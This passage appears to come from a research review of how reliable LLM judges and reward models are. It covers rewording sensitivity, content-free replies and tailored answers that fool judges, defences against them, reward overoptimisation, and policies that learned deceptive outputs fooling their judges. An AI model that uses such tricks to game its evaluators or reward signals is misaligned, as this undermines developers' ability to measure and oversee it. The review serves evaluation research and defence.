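Much of the instability on coherence came from the five-point scale, where a small shift in judgment can change the rating. Most of the changed ratings moved by only one point. When the researchers merged the ratings into "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3), the effect shrank to −7.4 points but was still the largest of the four.

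Seven of the 25 judges come from one company, and related models tend to share weaknesses, so the judges' results are not independent evidence. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore grouped the judges by company and tested whether the average effect was reliably larger than two points. They found that it was for coherence and accuracy, but could not establish this for the other two tasks. Treating the judges as independent would have made all four effects look well established.

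The subtraction can make an erratic judge look steady, because its agreement with itself is already low before the wording changes. On coherence, Llama 3 8B repeated its ratings every time when the prompt was identical and 66.8% of the time when the wording changed, an effect of −33.2 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated its ratings 67.0% of the time on identical prompts and 61.6% after rewording, an effect of −5.4 points. DeepSeek looks far steadier by this measure, although its ratings changed more often in both tests. The researchers therefore did not interpret results for judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time on a task, which excluded 11 of 98 results.

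Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern when run inside an agent program that sent it 50 items at a time. Its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the apparent effect of rewording shrank from −20.6 to −12.4 points. The judge had become less reliable even though it appeared less sensitive to wording. Testing a judge through the ordinary interface may therefore reveal little about how it behaves in the software that will run it.

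A judge's ratings can be stable without being accurate. On coherence, the most accurate judge matched the experts' rating 45.2% of the time. A judge that always answered 4 would have been perfectly stable and matched the experts' rating 34.8% of the time.

### Small edits to a scoring prompt

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made even smaller changes to prompts that ask for a rating. They added typing errors to five words, inserted three line breaks, or replaced five verbs and adjectives with synonyms. Seven general-purpose models rated summaries, dialogue replies, chatbot answers and images with each version of the prompt.

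To separate the judge's behaviour from the quality of the texts, the team borrowed a method from educational testing. Examiners use item response theory to estimate a student's ability and the difficulty of each question from the same set of results. Here the text takes the place of the student and each version of the prompt the place of a question:

P(rating is at least k) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(θ − β))

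The quality of a text, θ, is the same for every version of the prompt. Each version has its own α, which describes how sharply ratings change with quality, and its own threshold β for each rating k. When a text's quality equals the threshold for a 4, the judge has a 50% chance of giving it at least 4. If its quality is one unit above that threshold and α is 2, the chance is 88%.

The researchers derived two measures from this model. Prompt consistency is how much the spread of quality among texts with the same rating varies between versions of the prompt. They accepted variation of up to 10% of the average. Marginal reliability is the share of variation in the estimated qualities that reflects real differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates. They required at least 0.7.

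No model met both standards on every aspect. GPT-4o met them for the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries, with variations of 5% or 6%, but its variation for coherence was 29%. All seven models fell short when judging whether a dialogue reply was understandable, with a reliability of 0.34 to 0.53. Larger models were usually more stable than smaller ones from the same family when judging text, but not when judging images. Bellibatlu and colleagues found no such pattern among three sizes of Qwen3, but the two studies measure stability differently.

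More detailed prompts often reduced variation. For the naturalness of dialogue, GPT-4o's variation fell from 28% to 10% with detailed instructions, and to 1% when it also had to reason before giving a rating. Choi and colleagues recommend both, but adding reasoning to the detailed prompt increased the smaller GPT-4o mini's variation on all five aspects of dialogue, from 21% to 47% for naturalness.

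Prompt consistency can miss some changes that users would care about. If a new wording made a judge rate every text exactly one point higher, texts that had shared a rating would still share one, so the measure would not change. But if 4 were the pass mark, texts previously rated 3 would now pass. The measure also does not account for differences between identical runs. The team reduced these differences by using the models' least random setting, but several judges in JudgeSense gave different answers on identical runs often enough that such differences are worth checking.

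### Putting both kinds of test in one tool

Dev and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, built an open-source tool that creates both sensitivity and invariance tests for a user's own judge and data. A language model either rewrites an answer so that the correct verdict changes or edits only its layout, wording or length. A second model checks the result, and a person can accept, correct or reject each edit. The tool also repeats some items unchanged.

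GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick served as judges on two safety benchmarks and a collection of school essays. They mainly gave yes-or-no verdicts on the safety benchmarks and marked the essays from 1 to 6. The table shows average scores for the four judges.

| Test (score in %) | FORTRESS, misuse | HarmBench, harmful content | PERSUADE, essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same item repeated | 83.3 | 68.2 | 37.5 |
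| Layout changed, three versions | 72.5–82.5 | 50.0–61.7 | 35.0–52.5 |
| Paraphrased | 57.5 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| Made longer | 65.0 | 76.7 | 42.5 |
| Meaning changed so that the verdict should flip | 50.0 | 63.3 | – |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout disturb judges more than paraphrasing does. This is doubtful for the essays, because the judges scored about the same after changes in layout as they did on unchanged items (37.5%, first row of the table). These low scores mostly reflect the difficulty of giving exactly the expected mark on a six-point scale. Layout did seem to matter on HarmBench, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing lowered scores more. The tests used only about ten items from each benchmark, so a single item could change a judge's score by around ten points.

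The most worrying result is the 50% on FORTRESS after edits that should have flipped the verdict. If it holds up on a larger sample, the judges' consistency on that benchmark would be weak evidence that they judge well, because they also kept their verdicts when the correct answer had changed.

The tool can also edit records of what an AI agent did over many steps. The team planted rule violations in 16 such records and corrected violations in 16 others. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the planted violations, while the other three judges each caught 14. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 12 of the corrected records, while the others each accepted 15. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were therefore equally accurate overall, but tended to make different errors.

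### When the edit itself is at fault

An invariance test is fair only if the edit leaves quality unchanged, and automatic edits often change slightly more than intended. One item in reWordBench asks for two species that live in the ocean, and the better answer is "Dolphin and shark." Conversion to speech and back turns this into "Dolphin in Shark," and a judge is right to mark it down. Wu and colleagues required some edited texts to remain similar to the originals according to another model, and checked a small number by hand, but they do not guarantee that the edits preserved meaning.

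Other edits test whether a model can read the text at all. When the team encoded requests with a cipher, one 8-billion-parameter reward model's score fell from 92% to 28%. A model that cannot decode the request has no basis for choosing the answer that suits it, which is a different limitation from being swayed by irrelevant details.

Edits can also make the original label wrong. If people preferred an answer partly for its clear style, rewriting both answers in the same style may remove the reason for their choice. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* therefore applies its style and length edits only to pairs that have an objectively correct answer and come from the same source model.

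Rewording instructions carries the same risk. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense after reviewers examined it. One instruction reversed the meaning of the answers, so judges that understood both wordings appeared to contradict themselves. The correct answer also always came first, so a judge that always chose A would have scored perfectly. The new version includes automatic checks for both faults and prints all 20 instructions so that readers can compare them. No independent person or model has confirmed that each pair asks for the same judgment, a check that Weng and colleagues did make for their reworded safety policies.

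Edits made by software still need human review. When Dev and colleagues used a model to plant 16 violations in agents' records, a reviewer had to correct 14 of them, mainly because the model's safeguards interfered with the edits.

Finally, templates can reveal only the faults that someone thought to look for. An evaluator could also learn the templates in training. UniEval's training data included shuffled words and altered names, so a high score on Sai and colleagues' versions of those edits would be weak evidence that it handles other errors well. Similarly, if a reward model is trained on paraphrases, testing it on paraphrases reveals little about how it handles other edits. The edits in reWordBench do not target a particular model's weaknesses, and Wu and colleagues expect that edits found by searching for one model's weaknesses would harm its performance more.

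## Outputs chosen to fool the evaluator

An adversarial input is a text that someone chooses, or searches for, to make an evaluator err. Testing an evaluator against such inputs requires a different measure:

average-case error = mean error rate over ordinary answers

worst-case error = highest error rate that any permitted answer can cause

A judge that scores 99.9% of ordinary answers correctly can still have a worst-case error rate near 100% if one phrase fools it every time and ordinary writers hardly ever use that phrase.

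In a worst-case test, finding a reply that fools the evaluator is more informative than failing to find one. One empty reply that reliably passes proves that the weakness exists. If 300 randomly drawn replies all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such replies would succeed. But an attacker needs only one that succeeds, and 1% of a million possible replies is still 10,000.

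### What the tester may know and change

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents RobustJudge, a framework for attacking judge models. The tester can change only the answer they submit, not competing answers or the judge's instructions or parameters. Some testers apply fixed templates and get no feedback. Others see the judge's scores or output probabilities, or practise on a different model whose internals they can inspect.

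Attacks can work far better when the attacker gets feedback from the judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) could query a GPT-4 judge but could not see its parameters or the test questions. They found a single reply that, given to every request, reached an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the benchmark's usual correction for length. Constant replies written only to persuade won less than 1% of the time, so a tester who tried only those would have thought the judge robust.

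The same thing happened with PAI-Judge, a commercial judging service from Alibaba. Six standard attacks barely changed its scores for one flawed answer, but a version of the answer that Li, Xu and colleagues tailored to the service received about 8 out of 10 overall. Because this result comes from a single answer, it doesn't show how common the weakness is.

### Replies with no content

An attacker can also fool a judge without any feedback. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges that are given a reference answer and only have to decide whether a reply matches it, which should be one of the easier jobs for a judge. The team became suspicious when a model in training began to earn rewards for replies that contained no solution.

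The experiment used ten empty replies. Four consisted of a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openers (phrases that announce a solution without giving one), some in other languages. Each judge graded every reply as an answer to each of about 18,000 questions from five benchmarks. Two cover general subjects, and the other three are GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (harder school mathematics) and AIME (competition problems). No reply answers any of the questions, so every acceptance is a false positive.

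The general-purpose judges all received the same prompt, with instructions to reject unclear or incomplete solutions. The specialised judges, fine-tuned to check answers, used their own prompts. The table shows average false positive rates over the ten replies, followed by the highest rate for any one reply on any benchmark.

| False positive rate (%) | Multi-subject | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Highest |
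|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
| Omni-Judge, specialised | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 54.1 |
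| General-Verifier, specialised | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 87.0 |

On the multi-subject benchmark, LLaMA3-70B accepted 66% of the empty replies, GPT-4o 10% and Claude 4 under 1%. But on the AIME mathematics problems, Claude 4 accepted 28%, nearly eight times GPT-4o's rate. A developer who had tested only general subjects would therefore have picked the wrong judge for competition problems.

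Averages also hide the worst case, which matters because someone trying to cheat would always use the reply that works best. General-Verifier accepted six of the ten replies on at most 0.1% of AIME problems, but it accepted one opener on 87% of them.

### Larger judges and longer reasoning

Larger judges often had higher false positive rates. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, but its verdicts hardly agreed with GPT-4o's (a kappa of 0.10), so it was of little use as a judge. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

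Zhao and colleagues suggest that large models solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the reply. Zhou and colleagues had observed models solving problems while checking other models' solutions. If this is the cause, hiding the question should help, because the judge then has nothing to solve. Zhao's team tried this with two Qwen models. In a separate test, they asked the judges to reason step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts.

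| Average false positive rate (%) | 72B, standard | 72B, reasoning and voting | 72B, no question | 7B, standard | 7B, reasoning and voting | 7B, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 34.6 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 34.5 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 23.9 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 81.0 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 51.6 | 6.1 |
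| AIME | 54.0 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |

Hiding the question nearly eliminated the 72-billion-parameter model's errors in mathematics, as the explanation predicts. It also predicts more false positives on problems that a judge can solve. Qwen2.5-72B does have a higher false-positive rate on school arithmetic than on competition problems, but LLaMA3-70B and Claude 4 show the opposite pattern, so there must be another cause as well.

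Reasoning and voting helped the larger Qwen model on general subjects but made the smaller one worse on all five benchmarks. The two LLaMA models mostly improved, although the larger one accepted 96.7% of empty replies on GSM8K, up from 83.4%. Voting corrects errors that vary between attempts, but if the same weakness affects all five attempts, the majority is wrong too. The experiments always combined reasoning and voting, so their separate effects are unknown.

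Hiding the question from the evaluator looks like the better remedy for mathematics, but answers to many general questions cannot be judged without the question. Zhao and colleagues also do not report how hiding it affects accuracy on ordinary answers.

### Training on truncated answers

Their main remedy was to train a new judge. They started with 160,000 existing examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's reply and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence, and labelled that sentence as an incorrect answer. These sentences typically restate the task without solving anything. The team checked that none of the ten test replies appeared among them.

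They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples. The resulting models, called Master-RMs, accepted on average 0.1% and 0.8% of the empty replies, respectively. Their highest acceptance rates for any one reply were 2.9% and 5.4%.

Training on so many rejected examples could have made the judges reject everything, so the team also tested them on ordinary answers. The smaller Master-RM agreed with GPT-4o on 2,500 answers with a kappa of 0.91, and with the majority of five human annotators on 500 answers with a kappa of 0.90. GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators was also 0.90. The larger Master-RM had a kappa of 0.89 with GPT-4o and 0.87 with the annotators.

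These results are good, but the truncated answers account for less than half of the improvement. An earlier team had trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the original 160,000 examples alone, producing a judge called Multi-sub RM.

| 7-billion-parameter judge | Average false positives (%) | Highest (%) | Kappa with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no judge training | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
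| Multi-sub RM, 160,000 examples | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 |
| Master-RM, 180,000 examples | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 |

Ordinary judge training lowered the false positive rate by about 11.5 percentage points, and the truncated answers lowered it by one more. Nearly all of that last point came from NaturalReasoning, where the average rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. Multi-sub RM already had almost no false positives on the other four benchmarks. It was also far harder to fool than Qwen2.5-72B, the model that labelled its training data.

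### General robustness or a patch?

The ten test replies were new to the Master-RMs, but the six openers closely resemble the truncated sentences in the models' training data. A stricter test uses replies found by other researchers. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) gathered large collections of short replies that fool general-purpose judges. They counted a judge as failing on a question if any reply in a collection fooled it. By this measure, six general-purpose judges failed on over 90% of the questions in 22 of 24 judge-dataset combinations.

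They then tried such collections on Multi-sub RM and the smaller Master-RM:

| Questions lost (%) | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | Multi-subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-sub RM, new collection | 2.3 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Master-RM, new collection | 2.3 | 9.6 | 8.9 | 2.3 |
| Multi-sub RM, original ten replies | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Master-RM, original ten replies | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Both judges resisted far better than the general-purpose ones, but adding the truncated answers made almost no difference to how often the new replies succeeded. The truncated answers seem to protect against one family of inputs, and the judge they were added to was already fairly robust. The new replies had been collected against other models, so replies chosen to fool the Master-RM itself could succeed more often. However, when the team added the new replies to the end of wrong solutions instead of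 submitting them alone, neither judge accepted any of the solutions. This test is closer to what a dishonest answer would look like in practice.

Training a judge on more varied adversarial replies can help it reject unfamiliar ones. Li, Wu and Liu trained Omni-Judge to reject such replies, and its false positive rate on familiar ones fell from 99% to 0%. The rate was still about 30% on replies collected against unrelated models, because a few kinds of reply dominated the training data. Giving nine kinds equal weight reduced it to 10%. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, both versions of the training reduced the rate on unfamiliar replies from 98% to below 1%, so the benefit of variety depended on the judge.

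General-Verifier accepted one opener on 87% of AIME problems in the original study, but when Li, Wu and Liu tested it, it accepted none of the ten replies on any AIME problem. The two teams may have used different prompts or read the judge's output differently. The second result alone would have made General-Verifier look safe, so a clean result in one study can be weak evidence that a judge is robust.

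### Judges released in 2026

Newer judges can still be fooled. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried 14 kinds of empty or manipulative reply on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a reply consisting of a single symbol on 84.7% of the problems, but accepted each of the other 13 on at most 3.2%. Its average acceptance rate over all 14 was about 6%, and a tester who had left out that symbol would have found almost nothing wrong.

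This judge's prompt did not include the question, so leaving the question out is not a reliable defence either. With the same prompt, a related model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted any given reply on at most 1.5% of the problems. For xVerify, a small model built to check answers, the figure was at most 0.4%.

Accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect judges from being fooled. Lyu and colleagues compared a small DeepSeek model with a judge fine-tuned from it. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted the symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. A developer who saw only the accuracy figures would expect the fine-tuned judge to be harder to fool.

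The weakness can be smaller in other settings. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) tested short inputs of this type on five judges that decide whether a simulated attack on a computer system worked. At most 20% of verdicts changed, and three judges' verdicts never changed. A fixed rule in the same system, which looked for a marker, was fooled every time.

### Scoring or comparing

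Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that adding a short phrase to a poor answer can make a judge much more likely to prefer it, whatever the question. In RobustJudge, Li, Xu and colleagues tested whether such manipulation works better on judges that score a deliberately poor answer alone or on judges that compare it with a good reference. On translations, their strongest attack succeeded 94.6% of the time against scoring judges and 51.1% against comparing judges.

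They conclude that comparison offers partial protection, but "success" means different things in the two tests. In a comparison, the poor answer has to beat the reference. When scoring, the attack only has to produce a positive value of:

change in the judge's score − change in measured quality

Both changes are on a scale from 0 to 1. If the added text lowers measured quality by 0.05 and the judge's score stays the same, the result is +0.05, which still counts as a success. This may partly explain why attacks on GPT-5 had a success rate of 83% but an average effect of only 0.12, or about one point on a ten-point scale. The open model gpt-oss-120B was clearly more vulnerable, with a success rate of 92% and an average effect of 0.26.

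The comparison figure has the opposite problem, because it includes mistakes that a judge would have made without any attack. The team also found that an attacked answer came first less often when it had more competitors, and the rate fell most sharply between two candidates and three. Some drop is to be expected, since a judge choosing at random would pick the attacked answer 50% of the time from two candidates and 33% from three.

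### Defences compared

RobustJudge also compares eight defences on translation. Three screen answers before judging. Of these, two reject text to which a language model assigns low probability, either as a whole or in short stretches, and the third uses another language model to check whether the answer looks manipulated. A fourth defence, re-tokenisation, breaks the words into different pieces before the judge processes them. The other four change the judge's prompt, for example by marking where the answer begins and ends, repeating the instructions after it, or warning about manipulation.

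The team measured how often attacks still succeeded and how much normal judging survived. For the screening methods, the second figure is the share of honest answers they let through. For the others, it reflects how well the judge's usual scores were preserved. A combined measure gives both kinds of harm equal weight:

combined risk = (attacks that succeed + normal judging lost) / 2

| Defence (%) | Attacks that succeed | Normal judging kept | Combined risk |
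|---|---|---|---|
| None (calculated) | 59.7 | 100.0 | 29.9 |
| Language model as detector | 27.3 | 66.7 | 30.3 |
| Marking the answer's limits | 61.1 | 93.4 | 33.9 |
| Warning in the prompt | 61.8 | 93.0 | 34.4 |
| Repeating the instructions | 63.8 | 92.2 | 35.8 |
| Structured prompt (StruQ) | 59.8 | 84.1 | 37.9 |
| Improbable stretches rejected | 21.7 | 40.0 | 40.8 |
| Improbable text rejected | 27.7 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
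| Re-tokenisation | 16.8 | 29.7 | 43.6 |

Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that the language-model detector offers the best balance. By their combined measure, though, using no defence is about as good as the detector, which rejected a third of honest answers. They do not list the result for using no defence, but it follows from the reductions they report for most of the defences.

Equal weights suit few real cases. If one answer in a thousand is an attack, losing a third of the honest ones does far more harm than the detector prevents. The detector may be worth using if every answer comes from someone with a strong reason to cheat. The results also varied widely between the six translation directions, so small differences in the table mean little.

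Changing the judge's prompt can matter more than adding a warning to it. Under one attack, Mistral-7B failed to pick the reference in 37.5% of comparisons with a simple prompt and 96.3% with a more elaborate one. The team adjusted the elaborate prompt piece by piece, using OpenChat-3.5 as the judge, and reduced Mistral's failure rate to 14.2%. OpenChat's own average failure rate over three attacks rose from 2.1% to 6.1% after the adjustment, although the team reports that the new prompt consistently beats the existing ones.

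Developers can also replace the judge with a fixed rule that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three programs that do this for mathematics. Over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on a difficult dataset they recognised only 78% of the correct answers, because a right answer can take a form that the rule does not cover. The security-testing example shows that a rule can also be fooled if it checks something easy to forge, as a marker can be. Mathematical answers are safer to check because a correct number is hard to produce without solving the problem.

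Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found no defence shown to work against all the main kinds of error. An evaluator with a low false positive rate may reject many correct answers. One reward model in the survey accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. RobustJudge tested defences only against attackers who did not know which defence was in use. An attacker who knew could adapt, so the attack success rates in the table are probably too low for a service whose defences are public or easy to guess.

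## Training a model against its evaluator

Training a model against an evaluator can produce adversarial inputs even when nobody sets out to write any. When the evaluator's scores serve as the reward, each round of training makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the evaluator overrates them. For example, an evaluator's slight preference for confident wording may hardly matter on ordinary answers, but after a thousand training steps nearly every answer may sound confident.

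Training a model against an evaluator tests the evaluator in a way that a fixed dataset cannot, because the model's outputs keep shifting further towards whatever the evaluator overrates. When the evaluator's score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, researchers call it overoptimisation or reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues first noticed that judges accept empty replies after one of their own training runs went wrong in this way.

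### Measuring the effect with a gold judge

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of how optimising against a reward model affects the quality of answers. Having people rate the answers at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and treated its preferences as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised policies against the proxies and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

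Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning are two ways to optimise a model's answers against a learned evaluator. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers to a request and the evaluator picks the one it scores highest. This leaves the model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning uses the evaluator's scores to update it.

To measure how far the answers had moved from the starting policy's, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

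KL = average of log(probability under the optimised policy / probability under the starting policy)

The average is over answers from the optimised policy. The logarithm is natural, and the unit is the nat. At 5 nats, a typical answer is about 150 times as likely as it was at the start. For best-of-n selection, the distance depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves described the gold judge's average score:

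best-of-n selection: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy's average score is set to zero. The constant α determines how fast quality improves at first, and β determines how strongly overoptimisation then reduces it. Both depend on the evaluator and must be estimated from data.

If α is 1 and β is 0.25 (values invented for illustration), true reward under best-of-n selection peaks at d = α / (2β) = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers.

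| Answers to choose from | KL (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers gives hardly better results than choosing from four, although the proxy score is higher. For reinforcement learning, true reward peaks where log d = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is at about 7.4 nats, and true reward falls back to its starting level by about 55 nats.

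Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. They then extended the experiment to 60,000, and the curve predicted the new results well.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before quality declined. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons brought no improvement, unlike training on four times as many comparisons.

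In a comparison of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. It started out better and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This evidence is limited because it covers only two sizes.

A common safeguard is to reduce the reward as the policy moves further from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance the gold judge's score was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

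They also considered why true reward falls instead of just levelling off. One possible source of error is random noise in the proxy's scores. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero, then:

expected true reward = proxy score × variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected true reward of 1. The proxy overestimates the reward, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, so this kind of noise cannot cause a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers that no longer resemble the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

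A natural remedy is to collect new comparisons during training and retrain the proxy, much as Singh and colleagues' judges improved on newer models' answers after retraining. If a developer covers the same total distance in k equal stages and retrains the proxy for each, the reinforcement-learning curve predicts this gain:

gain in true reward = β × d × log k

The formula assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

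*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these curves to DPO and similar methods, which need no separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts as a substitute for true reward, the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimisation therefore occurs even without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not reduce it and may have made it worse.

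*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) relates true reward to the amount of preference data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold judge, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. Performance was roughly proportional to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Here M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence allowed from the starting policy. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from that policy brings no more benefit. More data raises this limit slowly, since a developer with 1,000 comparisons needs a million to double log M, and performance at the limit then rises by only about 41%. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments and held for both best-of-n selection and another optimisation method.

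### When the gold judge is wrong

All these experiments treat a model's verdict as the truth. One sample question from Gao and colleagues is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which is correct, and the gold judge gave it 0.48. From 100 answers, the proxy picked a sentence about tornadoes, and the gold judge's score of −0.34 revealed the mistake. From 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about potholes, which the gold judge gave 0.55, higher than its score for the correct answer.

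One riddle proves little, and the curves average over many questions. But if a proxy and its gold judge make the same mistake, the experiment counts the mistake as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models' errors may be correlated, and that even a model that reproduced the labels perfectly could differ from what people want. They add that a policy's outputs could actively manipulate the evaluator. They believe their own models were too weak to do this, but warn that the curves may not hold for more capable ones.

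### Judges that reason before scoring

In March 2026, researchers at Meta and Yale repeated the design with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They tested whether a judge that writes out its reasoning is a safer source of rewards than one that scores immediately. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9.

The team trained judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these scores. The non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned only to predict the score. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

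reward = 1 − (judge's score − gold judge's score)² / 81

A judge that was three points off therefore lost 9/81, or about 0.11. This second stage mainly fixed formatting problems, such as endless repetition, reducing them from 5–10% of the judges' outputs to less than 1%.

Each judge then supplied the reward for three policies, which started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training used about 117,000 requests that the judges had not seen and ran for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 further requests at different points during training.

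Before any policy training, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges showed similar agreement with the gold judge. The team measured this on 738 fixed examples using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The non-reasoning judge, with 14 billion parameters, scored 87.8, which fell between the scores of the reasoning judges with 4 billion parameters (85.9) and 8 billion parameters (89.3).

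In training, nearly all the policies eventually earned close to the maximum of 9 from the judge that was training them. With non-reasoning judges, however, the gold judge's score rose and then fell sharply for all three policies and every size of judge. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, which fits the pattern Gao and colleagues found for larger proxies. With the two reasoning judges, the gold judge's score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

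When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had earned these high scores with deceptive outputs, which misled both the gold judge and the judge used in training. The scores alone therefore don't show that written reasoning solved the problem. The Llama policy consistently used the same kind of deception in the 100 answers they inspected. The gold judge's instructions already required very low scores for answers crafted to win high ones. The team rewrote the instructions several times to target this deception, but the gold judge still missed it.

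The deception also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge. Arena-Hard-V2 uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On its creative writing subset, the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6% against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. This put a small model above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, which scored 92.4%. On the benchmark's harder technical requests, the Llama policy scored 39.1%. The policies built on Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so their deception carried over less well to GPT-4.1.

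### Which features of the judge mattered

The team then changed the judges one feature at a time. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on the fixed test, and how the gold judge's scores changed for policies trained with that judge.

| Judge used in training | Agreement on the fixed test | Gold judge's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
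| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Became very high |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Became very high |
| 4B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, but below the full version |
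| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking |

The gold judge wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each request. With these rubrics, the non-reasoning judge had the best agreement in the table, but the policies trained against it still ended up exploiting it. A developer who chose a judge by accuracy on the fixed test would have picked the non-reasoning judge with rubrics.

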